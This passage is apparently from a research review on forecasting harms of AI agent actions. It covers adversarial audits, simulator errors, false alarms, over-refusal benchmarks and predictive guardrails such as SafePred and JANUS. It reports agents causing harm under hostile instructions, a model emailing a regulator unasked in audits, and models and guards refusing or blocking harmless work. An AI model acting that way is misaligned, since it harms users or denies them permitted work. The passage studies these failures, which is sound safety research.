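For Claude 4.5 Opus, Jones and colleagues used the requests that had produced the most severe harms in the smaller model, and people checked every reported success. The last column here is calculated from the published rates:

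| Tasks | Model revising the requests | Harm according to the evaluator | Harm confirmed by people | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 80.0% | 60.0% | 75% |
| Operating system | GPT-5 | 93.3% | 56.7% | 61% |
| Several applications | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 80.0% | 66.7% | 83% |
| Several applications | GPT-5 | 90.0% | 80.0% | 89% |

On operating-system tasks, GPT-5 had the highest reported rate and the lowest confirmed rate, as you would expect if a better search were finding more of the evaluator's mistakes. But on tasks involving several applications, GPT-5 did better on both measures. The groups were small, so neither pattern is reliable. The table shows that a reported success rate can be far too high, even when the events happen on a real desktop.

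Many of these weaknesses are shared by more than one model. When 117 confirmed requests were run three times on each of seven other agents, 35.0% to 53.8% caused harm at least once, depending on the agent. One recurring pattern was a vague clean-up request that leads an agent to delete too much, which is close to the backup case. The search can't show how often real users write such requests.

### Severity against realism

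Searching harder for severe outcomes can make the stories less realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studied audits in which an auditor model invents a situation, plays the user and the tools, and tries to get another model to misbehave. The paper reports the realism win rate, which is how often a judge shown one audit and one real conversation picks the audit as more realistic. Audits the judge could not tell from real conversations would score about 50%. Ordinary audits scored 10% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the tested model, 2% with Opus 4.8 and 1% with GPT-5.5.

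The researchers compared two ways of using roughly the same amount of extra computation. One gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30 and let it go back and try other branches. The other had it draft several versions of each move, revise them after criticism and keep the most realistic. The worst branch from the longer search contained more concerning behaviour than the revised audits, but was far less realistic. For Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic branch had a realism win rate of only 18%, against 28% for the revised audits. The branches were three to five times as long as ordinary audits, which may explain some of the gap.

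Making the audits more realistic also changed what they found. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5's worst behaviour was often drastic action that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when the auditor staged proven wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody to turn to. The realistic audits never combined all three, and the behaviour became less common. In realistic audits of Sonnet 4.6, the model went along with harm placed inside routine work, which is a less conspicuous failure. The drawback was that the realistic audits strayed further from the harm the researchers had told the auditor to look for.

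Starting from a real record may avoid some of this trade-off. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real coding sessions partway through and had an auditor continue them toward a chosen situation, such as one where the agent needs to edit a file it has no permission to change. The continued sessions had a realism win rate of 0.42, close to the 0.43 that untouched sessions scored against other real ones. Audits built from scratch scored 0.29. Similarly, a search for ways the backup deletion could go wrong should probably start from the server's actual logs.

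These win rates measure whether a transcript looks genuine. A transcript can read exactly like a real server log and still describe something the server could not do, so realism is a weaker test than the validity checks on ToolEmu and AutoElicit.

### What a found path proves

The main reason to search adversarially is that harmless samples are weak evidence of safety. Three thousand harmless rollouts still leave open a risk of 1 in 1,000, and they don't show where the risk lies. Finding one harmful path proves that the harm is reachable in the simulator. If the simulator has discrete events, the path's probability is also a lower bound on the simulator's total harm rate, because other paths can only add to it. The developer can then check what the path depends on, such as whether the newer backups are incomplete.

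The search may find a harm that is possible only in the simulator. Suppose the simulator wrongly lets the agent's command reach the live database, and gives a 1 in 200 chance that the deletion wipes it. On the real server, the agent has no access to that database. The false story scores 100 − 5.3 = 94.7, higher than the true story's 93.1. The log-probability term does not correct this error, because it uses the simulator's own probabilities and so penalizes a false story too little when its simulated probability is too high.

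Plain sampling would produce this mistake in 1 rollout in 200, but the search returns it every time. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) explains the general problem for agents trained in simulators. Developers usually fit a simulator to be accurate on average, but an optimiser's results depend on the worst error it can exploit. Wang and colleagues warned that an optimiser choosing plans will favour errors that make harmful plans look safe. A search for harm instead favours false predictions of harm.

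*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a simulator as exploitable if it ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another when the real world ranks them the other way round. It proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. The proof covers any reward, so it should also apply to a search whose actions are disturbances and whose reward is harm. It shows that such reversals exist, but not that they are common. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed guarantee against exploitability holds, which is a reason to keep searches short.

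Even the aviation simulator had gaps of this kind. Some near-collisions began with a pilot suddenly swerving toward another aircraft. Lee and colleagues note that the simulator left out the early warning of nearby traffic that real pilots get, so these events are even rarer than it predicted. In another case, they doubted whether the aircraft could have reached their starting positions. Language models are much less exact simulators. *SpecOps* (2026) warns that they may hallucinate how an operating system behaves, and *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests them against executable programs because such errors are otherwise hard to see.

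### Checking what the search returns

The easiest check is to discard paths below a plausibility floor, as in a worst-case prompt. The floor has to apply to the whole path, because five independent events that each look reasonable at 1 in 10 have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of all happening. Where possible, the probabilities of the events should come from maintenance records or similar sources, not from the simulator.

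Human review catches errors that a floor would miss. The confirmed shares for ToolEmu and AutoElicit suggest that reviewers will reject roughly a fifth to a third of the findings, and each rejected finding takes someone's time to review. Reviewers also need the right knowledge. For example, a security expert can see that a story about wiping the live database makes sense in general, but may not know that this agent lacks access to it.

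The strongest check is to replay the path in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real system. For the backup deletion, an engineer could copy the server, delete the old archives, break the copy's database and try to restore it. The replay would disprove the false story, because the agent's command would not touch the database. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) uses a similar standard, with programs that check the environment's state and the record of tool calls as well as the agent's replies to determine the outcome.

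Judging an agent's written reply is a poor substitute for checking what it does. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents hostile instructions and had a judge model decide from each written reply whether the agent had accepted them. In separate runs, the agents had working tools in a sandbox, and a program checked for harmful changes. Of the 347 harms in the sandbox, 291 occurred in cases that had passed the text check. Both sets of runs covered 12,000 cases, of which 1,834 failed the text check. If these were the same cases, the sandbox harm rate was about 3% whether the text had passed or failed. Some of the mismatch must come from agents behaving differently in the two runs, but a text judge that predicts harm this poorly also can't confirm that a severe outcome found by a search is real.

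Replay is slow, so it is practical for only a few findings. According to the taxonomy of benchmarks, ToolEmu takes about 15 minutes and a real sandbox about 8 hours, so confirming ten paths from scratch could take two working weeks. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) proposes three stages: adding uncertainty and tool failures to the simulator, moving selected scenarios to sandboxed copies of real applications, and running limited trials in real workflows, with human approval for consequential actions. A company that already has a test copy of its server can skip much of the setup work.

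Some harms cannot be replayed in a sandbox, such as a patient's reaction to a drug or customers' response to lost records. For those, the developer has only floors and reviewers. Replay also does not show how likely a failure is. The engineer who broke the database on purpose learned that the company could not recover from it, but still needs the maintenance records to know how often it breaks.

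## False alarms: invented harms and inflated probabilities

The methods above produce more warnings than developers can replay in a sandbox. Some warnings describe invented harms, which could not follow from the action, such as the agent wiping a live database that it has no access to. Others greatly overstate the probability of a possible harm, for example by giving a 5% chance that two fires destroy the server room and the off-site copies on the same night. Developers can rule out the database harm by checking the server's access settings, but to correct the 5% estimate they need some idea of how often fires happen.

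A correct warning can also count as false if the harm is missing from the reference list. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 texts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. A finding counted as correct only if it matched a planted error by location and wording. Reviews in a fresh session averaged 4.5 findings, of which 1.4 matched and 3.1 counted as false. But the same model had written the texts, so they may contain errors that nobody planted, and finding one would lower the measured precision. The links missing from the STPA handbook had the same effect.

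### When more false alarms are worth it

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 20 of which would lead to severe harm. The rates in this table are hypothetical. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that get a warning.

| Method | Recall | False-alarm rate | Correct warnings | False warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain forecast | 50% | 1% | 10 | about 100 | 9% |
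| Worst-case prompt | 90% | 20% | 18 | about 2,000 | 0.9% |

The worst-case prompt has very low precision, but it catches eight more harms than the plain forecast. Whether they are worth the extra work depends on the cost of a missed harm, L, and the cost of checking a warning, C. If every check gives the right answer and a confirmed warning always prevents the harm, the worst-case prompt requires about 1,904 more checks to prevent eight more harms, or 238 checks per harm. It is therefore better than the plain forecast if L is more than 238 times C. For example, if a check takes $20 of an engineer's time, a missed harm has to cost more than about $4,760 for the worst-case prompt to be better.

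More generally, if a share π of actions leads to harm, and the second method raises recall by ΔR and the false-alarm rate by ΔF, it is worth using when

L/C > 1 + (1 − π)ΔF / (πΔR).

The threshold rises as harms get rarer. With 2 harmful actions in 10,000 instead of 20, it would be about 2,375. The same formula can compare the two methods with checking nothing and with checking everything:

| Cost of a missed harm, in checks | Cheapest policy |
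|---|---|
| Under 11 | Check nothing |
| 11 to 238 | Check the plain forecast's warnings |
| 238 to 3,993 | Check the worst-case prompt's warnings |
| Over 3,993 | Check every action |

In the backup example, one deletion in 1,000 leads to a loss of 5,000 units. At that rate, the last two thresholds change to about 476 and 7,993. If a check uses up one unit, which is the entire gain from a deletion, the worst-case prompt is the best choice despite its false alarms.

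This calculation assumes that people check the thousandth warning as carefully as the first. Only about 1 in 112 of the worst-case prompt's warnings is correct, and someone who has dismissed a hundred in a row may dismiss the next one too. If the checkers act on all ten correct warnings from the plain forecast, they have to act on more than 56% of the correct ones from the worst-case prompt for it to prevent more harm. Too many false reports can also end the checking altogether. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that the project behind curl, a widely used file-transfer program, permanently closed its scheme for rewarding people who report flaws after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

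A method doesn't have to be especially bad to have a precision of 1%. If only 20 office tasks in 10,000 were harmful, even the models that Zhou and colleagues tested with thinking on would have a precision of about 1–2%.

### Critics that invent problems

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) is one of the clearest studies of invented problems. It evaluates CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors then compared critiques of the code without knowing who or what had written them. They rated whether each critique identified the inserted bug, missed anything severe, and contained a nitpick or a fake problem.

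CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, spending a median of about fifty minutes per example. It also invented more bugs than they did. A critique with more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a fake one. Across the models in the study, those that invented more bugs also tended to catch more.

The researchers used a search to control this trade. For each piece of code, the program generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

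predicted rating + λ × number of passages criticised,

where the predicted rating came from a model trained on the contractors' judgements. Four values of λ produced critiques that commented on two to five passages on average. Raising λ made critiques more comprehensive but added spurious claims. OpenAI describes this as a configurable trade-off between precision and recall. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training other models, and the break-even formula shows why there is no general answer: it depends on what a miss and a check cost.

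One CriticGPT critique contains both a real problem and an exaggerated one. ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open files only from one safe directory. CriticGPT correctly flagged that the function compared only the start of the file path, so a directory with a name that began the same way would pass. It also flagged that opening files in read-only mode could create vulnerabilities. A worst-case list for the backup deletion could easily have the same mix, with the incomplete newer backups next to a warning about the script's log format.

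Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, and could delete or edit them, wrote critiques about as comprehensive as the model's own but with fewer invented problems. They often deleted comments and seldom added any, so they mostly filtered the problems the model had found.

The critic also reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a first contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. This is good evidence that the critic found problems people had missed, but the 24% covers only answers the critic flagged, and a convincing false claim may have persuaded some contractors. In about three quarters of the flagged answers, contractors accepted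 no serious problem. On difficult competition code, an early version of the critic did not significantly help people tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

Newer models still invent problems when they review code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models reject correct code, often with confident explanations that cite an unstated requirement or speculate about a failure. A consequence forecast might similarly warn that the deletion breaches the company's retention policy when no such policy exists. False alarm rates vary a lot between tasks. Most of the failures that ToolEmu identified were valid, whereas most of the flaws reported in Heelan's test were false.

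### Alarming words and harmful outcomes

Models can raise false alarms because they react to how a request sounds. In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program. They built a test of 600 requests to separate alarming wording from harmful outcomes. Each request has a background sentence that makes it sound risky or innocent and a question that determines whether an answer could do harm.

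Two combinations reveal the problem. If a harmful request sounds innocent, a model that goes by the wording will answer it. If a harmless request sounds alarming, the same model will refuse it. Wu and colleagues tested 12 models, including these six:

| Model | Answered harmful requests that sounded innocent | Refused harmless requests that sounded alarming |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 17.9% | 64.6% |
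| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.8% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 20.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 18.1% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.6% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 78.3% | 5.3% |

Each of the 12 models made at least one of these errors in more than 38% of cases, and models that did well on one generally did badly on the other. The paper concludes that reasoning makes over-refusal worse. The two Qwen3 models fit that conclusion, but the DeepSeek models, which also reason, seldom refused harmless requests and answered most harmful ones.

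Telling a model to think about consequences reduced harmful answers but caused more false alarms, in which the model refused requests unnecessarily. With no extra prompt, Qwen2.5-7B answered 35.3% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT and 65.6% of the requests in XSTest, which the researchers used to measure unnecessary refusal. A prompt about consequences lowered these figures to 6.3% and 50.0%, while a prompt about safety lowered them to 7.7% and 45.7%. The consequences prompt therefore did slightly better on both measures, with fewer harmful answers and fewer unnecessary refusals. For Mistral-7B, the consequences prompt also led to fewer unnecessary refusals than the safety prompt, but to slightly more harmful answers.

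Training on examples of reasoning about consequences had a similar effect. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 16.7% of the harmful requests that sounded innocent, down from 60.6%, but it refused 53.2% of the harmless requests that sounded alarming, up from 26.0%. Training on general safety reasoning gave 19.5% and 55.0%, so most of the change came from safety training of any kind. Reasoning about consequences was only two or three percentage points better on each measure. InvThink's training produced more extreme caution.

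The models seem to contain the information needed to avoid these errors. Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's internal states, using only requests whose outcomes were as harmful or harmless as their wording suggested. With states from the middle layers, the classifier could distinguish harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, even when the wording was misleading. This is another case of knowledge that is present in a model but missing from its output, though the study covers small open models' decisions to refuse requests, not written forecasts.

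A developer can test a forecaster for the same weakness by describing one action in two ways. For example, "purge the archive directory" and "tidy up the old archives" could refer to the same command run on the same files. If the forecaster warns about only the first, it is probably reacting to the word "purge".

### Why a listed harm seems more likely

Even when a harm is possible, listing it can lead people to overestimate its probability. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied this effect with fault trees, diagrams that divide the causes of a failure into branches. Their tree showed reasons why a car might not start, such as a battery or fuel problem, with a final branch for all other problems. People estimated how often each branch was to blame. When the researchers removed some of the named branches, people should have moved all of the missing probability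 to "all other problems", but they moved only part of it and gave the rest to the causes that were still named.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, published in 1994, explains such results by proposing that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has some support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability that A happens rather than B is

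P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose A consists of two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂. The theory says that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Naming the ways an event could happen can add support for it, and judging each way separately can add more. Suppose "the company loses its records" has a support of 1 and "the company keeps its records" has a support of 99, so the judged probability of loss is 1%. Mentioning disk failure, a software fault and ransomware might raise the support for loss to 2, making the probability about 2%. If someone rates the three routes separately and each has a support of 1 against 99, each gets 1% and the total is 3%, triple the original estimate, without any new information about the company's server.

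According to *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), people's estimates for the parts of an event reliably add up to more than their estimate for the whole, and the gap grows with the number of parts. The paper offers a different explanation, which is random noise in memory. Suppose someone estimates a probability by recalling past cases, and has a chance d of misreading each case. If the true probability is P, the average estimate is

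P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = P + d(1 − 2P).

For P = 0.001 and d = 0.02, this gives about 0.021, which is about 21 times the true probability. When P is close to zero, nearly all the cases are harmless, so nearly all the misreadings are harmless cases counted as harmful. Averaging many estimates doesn't remove the error, because the estimates are too high on average. If someone splits an event into n parts and estimates each separately, the total is (n − 1)d higher than the estimate for the whole event.

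Failure enumeration creates this situation. In the payroll example, the move to new software fails 5% of the time. If a model fills in a forty-entry grid and never gives an entry less than 1%, the entries add up to at least 40%. A developer who knows the overall failure rate can scale the entries down to match it, if they don't overlap. This would correct the total but could still leave a rare entry far too high compared with a common one.

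### Why an explained harm seems more likely

Writing a story about a harm can also inflate its estimated probability. Hirt and Markman's *Multiple Explanation* (1995) reviews experiments in which people explained a hypothetical event and then judged its probability. In the first, from 1977, people read psychiatric patients' case histories and explained why a patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical but still judged it more likely than people who had not explained it did. Later studies found the same effect for elections and sports. In one of them, people's extra confidence in a theory they had explained lasted at least a week.

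There are two main accounts of why this happens. One is that explaining an event makes reasons for it easier to recall. The other, from Koehler, is that a person who explains an event temporarily assumes it is true and then looks for evidence that fits. A pre-mortem prompt asks for this same assumption, so it may be a good way to find harms but a bad way to estimate how likely they are.

Hirt and Markman suggest having people explain a second outcome before they judge the first. In their first two experiments, this reduced the bias even when the second outcome was not the opposite of the first, apparently because it led people to think of further possibilities. The third experiment indicated that the effect depends on whether people find the second outcome plausible. For the backup deletion, a prompt could ask the model to explain how the deletion might lead to data loss, and then how it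 might lead to nothing worse than a day's delay in restoring a file.

### Evidence from language models

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 make incoherent probability judgements, in patterns that resemble people's. When the researchers repeated a question, the answers varied most for middling probabilities, as models of noise in human judgement predict. Larger language models tended to be more consistent.

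Newer models may be less prone to the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. An example is rating "the disk fails and the newer backups are incomplete" as more likely than "the newer backups are incomplete". *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-5 committed this error in 18.8% of its judgements and people in 58.5% of theirs. A vivid, detailed disaster should therefore mislead GPT-5 less often than it misleads a person, but an error rate of nearly one in five is still high for a model that rates thousands of harms.

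The evidence on splitting events into parts is less direct. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) had models assign numbers to probability words and checked whether opposites such as "likely" and "unlikely" added up to 100%. Some pairs did not. The paper notes that this test differs from splitting an event into its parts.

The closest result on the explanation effect is in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024), in which Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues tested PaLM 2 on questions from Google's internal prediction market. The model gave consistently higher probabilities when the prompt asked for a rationale. However, giving a rationale for a forecast is different from explaining an outcome that the prompt has already chosen. PaLM 2 also tended to guess that most events were unlikely, so the higher probabilities may have been corrections rather than inflation.

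A direct test would take little effort. A researcher could ask a model for the probability that a deletion leads to data loss, then ask about each route to the loss in a separate session and compare the total with the first answer. To test the explanation effect, the researcher could have the model estimate the probability of each loss with and without first writing an account of how it happened. Using plans with known failure rates would show which estimates were more accurate.

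### Rating harms without the stories

Both kinds of false alarm are reasons to separate finding harms from rating them. For the backup deletion, this could work as follows:

1. One model produces harms using a pre-mortem, a worst-case prompt or any other method.
2. A program reduces each harm to a single claim, such as "the company permanently loses its records within six months of the deletion".
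3. A fresh model receives the claim and the facts about the server, but not the story. It decides whether the harm could follow and what would have to be true.
4. If the harm is possible, the model estimates its probability.

A story can't influence a new session that never received it, but it stays in the first session's context even if the model is told to ignore it. If the new prompt also omits relevant facts, such as the failed nightly backups, the model may rate the loss as far-fetched. The prompt should therefore include the facts that the story depends on, without the narrative that connects them.

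Song's experiment with planted errors gives some support for using fresh sessions. Reviews in a fresh session had 31.5% precision and 27.1% recall, compared with 26.2% and 28.3% for a single review in the session where the text was written, and 21.0% and 22.7% for a second review in that session. The fresh session's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was significantly higher than the second review's but not significantly higher than the single review's. Asking a model "are you sure?" after it has listed its harms therefore looks like a poor way to remove false alarms. However, the experiment tested finding errors rather than rating errors someone else had found, and the records contain no raw output for checking the transcriptions.

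A review by a different model may add more than a review in a new session of the same model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found that one fresh review by the original model plus one by GPT-5.4 identified 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from a stronger reviewer. A lightweight model from another developer was no better than the original model.

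Agarwal told some reviewers to refute each suspected software flaw. Some saw only the claim, and others also saw the reasoning behind it. The process rejected about 79% of roughly 171 suspected flaws before anyone reported them to developers. When reviewers reassessed the severity of nine surviving flaws, they lowered it for eight, which suggests that the original reports exaggerated severity as well as probability. Agarwal did not test the process with any part removed, so the results don't show how much hiding the reasoning helped. They also don't show how many of the rejected flaws were real.

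A filter that discards real harms can cancel the benefit of a method with high recall. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) measured this using 200 bug warnings, of which 160 were false and 40 were real. Two of the filters left the final decision to a language model. The third, EVIDENT, had the model build a small test program for each warning and did not leave the decision to the model. With GPT-5.5, the results were:

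| Filter | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs removed (of 40) | Precision of the remaining warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BugLens, model decides | 127 | 14 | 44% |
| Codex, model decides | 124 | 18 | 38% |
| EVIDENT, test program | 102 | 0 | 41% |

Precision, which is calculated from the other two columns, is similar for all three filters, although two of them lost more than a third of the real bugs. Because there were only 40 real bugs, EVIDENT's true loss rate could still be as high as about 7%. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) found a similar problem in industry, where models filtered warnings much faster than people but kept less than the 90% of real bugs that companies expect a filter to keep.

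These rates can be applied to the worst-case prompt in the earlier calculation, though filters for harms may perform differently from filters for bugs. BugLens would leave about 12 correct warnings and 412 false ones. Using it would be better than the original options only if missing a harm were as bad as doing about 184 to 252 checks. Below that range the plain forecast is better, and above it the unfiltered prompt is. A filter like EVIDENT would leave all 18 correct warnings and about 724 false ones, so the worst-case prompt would beat the plain forecast once missing a harm was as bad as doing 79 checks, rather than 238. A filter for rare severe harms should therefore reject a warning only when it finds evidence against it, such as an access setting that rules the story out, and not just because a judge thinks the harm sounds unlikely.

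Agreement between judges does not replace such evidence. In Agarwal's work on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, ten dedicated reviewers unanimously confirmed a serious flaw, but one test on the actual software showed that it did not exist. In another project, the reviewers unanimously rejected a flaw that turned out to be real.

Estimating the probability of a harm that survives these checks is harder, and asking for more numbers may not help. On problems with exact answers, Jhang compared two prompts that asked for several estimates. The prompt that also asked for a weight on each estimate had an average error 2.75 percentage points higher, a difference 27 times the size of a 0.1% risk. Having the model break the problem into short arithmetic steps brought the error close to the minimum. For the backup deletion, the model could multiply the chance that the disk fails before the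 next full backup by the chance that the newer copies are incomplete. Past restore tests could supply the second number.

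## Whether harm forecasts lead to safer decisions

A warning prevents harm only if it changes what someone does. Developers have started to build predictive guardrails for AI agents, in which a model forecasts the consequences of each proposed action before the agent carries it out. The guardrail either shows the agent the forecast, which the agent can ignore, or blocks the action until the agent proposes a better one. A reactive guardrail checks only what is already visible. It would probably allow an agent to delete old archives because this looks like routine cleaning, whereas a predictive guardrail might predict that the deletion could leave the company without a complete backup.

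### SafePred

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, built a predictive guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. One of their examples is an agent that changes a computer's main Python version to get a single project running, and so breaks system services that depend on the old version. The guardrail works as follows:

1. Before the task, a language model turns written safety rules into a list of policies, including a general one that every action must serve the task.
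2. The agent proposes an action.
3. A forecasting model reads the action, the task, the policies, a text version of the screen and up to seven recent steps. It predicts what will change on the screen and whether the action could do something irreversible or obstruct later steps.
4. The model lists the policies that the action would violate, and a fixed rule converts the list into a risk score.
5. If the score is within a set threshold, the agent acts. Otherwise, the model explains the risk and suggests alternatives, the agent revises its action and plan, and the check starts again.

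The long-term forecast comes from a single prompt rather than a rollout, because Chen and colleagues consider multi-step simulation unreliable in this setting.

The experiments used a GPT-4o agent with Qwen3-Max as the forecaster. The OS-Harm benchmark covers both malicious instructions and the agent's own mistakes, while the WASP benchmark hides malicious instructions in web pages. HarmonyGuard is a reactive guardrail.

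| Test | Guardrail | Followed the policies | Completed the task | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm | None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| OS-Harm | HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 23.0% |
| OS-Harm | SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 34.0% |
| WASP | None | 54.8% | 63.1% | 51.2% |
| WASP | HarmonyGuard | 92.9% | 76.2% | 67.9% |
| WASP | SafePred | 97.6% | 97.6% | 96.4% |

The last column is the most convincing evidence, because a guardrail can't raise its values just by stopping the agent. But some of the gain may come from a strong model helping a weaker one with its task. When a small fine-tuned model wrote the forecasts on OS-Harm, compliance was still 94%, but completion was 23%, about the same as with no guardrail.

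There is much less evidence on delayed harms. The researchers classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks, such as storing a password in plain text. The agent followed the policies on 41 of these with no guardrail and on all 44 with SafePred. It also followed them on all 44 with a generic safety prompt, but then completed only one task. The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on these tasks as 35.0%, which is the figure for the whole benchmark and cannot be a share of 44 tasks. Subtracting the completed short-term tasks from the benchmark total leaves 11 of 44 completed with SafePred, compared with 10 without a guardrail. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly test immediate violations and lack delayed or cumulative harms.

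### JANUS

Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, trained a model to forecast harm instead of prompting an existing one. Their guard, Vanguard, writes a short summary of what the agent will probably do next, then labels the run safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. During training, each summary earned a reward of

(1 − λ) · similarity + λ · usefulness.

Similarity measures how well the summary matches what happened next in the training example. Usefulness depends mainly on how often the guard chooses the right label after reading the summary.

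On LPS-Bench, a test of planning in long computer tasks, the rate of unsafe outcomes was 84.2% without a guard, 7.5% with Vanguard, and 32.3% with the best other guard. The forecasts themselves seem to have helped. Across three benchmarks, the average unsafe rate was 12.3% when Vanguard judged without a forecast, 7.2% when it first wrote a summary of what it expected to come next, and 5.2% when it read a summary of what actually came next.

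A guard can look safer by obstructing legitimate work. At λ = 0.5, the agent completed 68.0% of harmless tasks, the same as with no guard. Raising λ to 0.75 cut the unsafe rate further, from 7.2% to 3.4%, but completion dropped to 46.4%. Xiong and colleagues measured completion of harmless tasks only on the AgentDojo benchmark, so there is no figure for how much legitimate work Vanguard stopped on LPS-Bench, where it did best.

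Vanguard would also be poor at preventing unlikely but severe harms, even with good forecasts. It blocks a run only if it labels the run "unsafe", meaning that harm will happen. If harm is possible but uncertain, it labels the run "potentially unsafe" and lets the agent continue. If deleting a backup leads to disaster one time in a thousand, the correct label is "potentially unsafe", so Vanguard would allow the deletion.

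### Advice compared with blocking

The baselines in both papers are safety prompts and other guards, so the comparisons don't separate the effect of the forecasts from the effect of interrupting the agent. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined these two effects more closely in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They ran four agent models in three modes: with no forecasts, with forecasts the agent could request and ignore, and with a gate that checked eligible actions and blocked those with too high a predicted risk. After a block, the agent had to propose a new action, which the gate checked again. Each model normally served as its own forecaster, using a single-prompt forecast like SafePred's.

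One environment, HarnessAudit, consists of digital office workflows. Its safety score, from 0 to 100, measures whether the agent keeps to the tools, data and information flows it is allowed to use. The completion score, also out of 100, gives partial credit.

| Agent model | Safety: no forecast | Safety: advice | Safety: blocking | Completion: no forecast | Completion: advice | Completion: blocking |
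|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Advice changed the safety score by −3.41 to +2.61 points. Some of this is probably noise, since Qwen's score without forecasts ranged from 76.8 to 78.8 across three separate baselines. However, advice lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 to 5.9 points with each of three forecasters, so it does seem to make that model less safe.

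Blocking raised the safety score for all four models. Completion did not fall for Gemini and fell by about one point for Qwen, but it fell by nearly 5 points for GPT-5.6-Terra and more than 8 for GLM.

The other environment, IS-Bench, consists of simulated household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan. Its main measure is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task and the safety checks confirmed that it did so safely. Blocking raised this share from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but lowered it by 0.6 to 7.1 points for the other three models. If runs with undetermined safety are excluded, GPT-5.6-Terra's share also rises slightly, from 29.4% to 31.6%.

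GPT-5.6-Terra never requested advice in the household tasks, yet its share of confirmed safe successes fell from 27.5% in the first mode to 22.0% in the advice mode. Forecasts can't have caused this drop, so it must come from chance or from the presence of the forecasting tool in the agent's instructions. Differences of a few points elsewhere in this environment could have the same causes.

When agents asked for forecasts, they usually reacted to them without becoming safer. In the office workflows, agents requested a forecast in 25–47% of tasks and changed their next action after 88–95% of forecasts, but the recorded rate of replacing an unsafe action with a safe one was only 0–20%.

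Blocking also used more tokens than the mode without forecasts, averaging about 850,000 per office task (6.3 times as many) and about 141,000 per household task (3.2 times as many). The extra tokens came from making the forecasts, repeating the history and policies, and revising blocked actions.

### Recall falls further ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven models as forecasters on recorded runs, which is the closest anyone has come to measuring recall in consequence forecasts. Each model received the history, a proposed action and some safety policies, and predicted whether a particular step would be risky and which policies it would violate. That step was the proposed action itself at horizon one, the action after it at horizon two, and so on, up to horizon six in the office workflows and three in the household tasks.

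Models often had high accuracy but low recall, because most steps are harmless. For example, if 50 of 1,000 steps are risky and a forecaster flags 10 of those and nothing else, it is 96% accurate and has perfect precision but misses 80% of the risks. In several models, recall dropped sharply after the first horizon while accuracy held fairly steady. The models also became worse at naming the right policy. The decline was uneven, and a few household results recovered at later steps.

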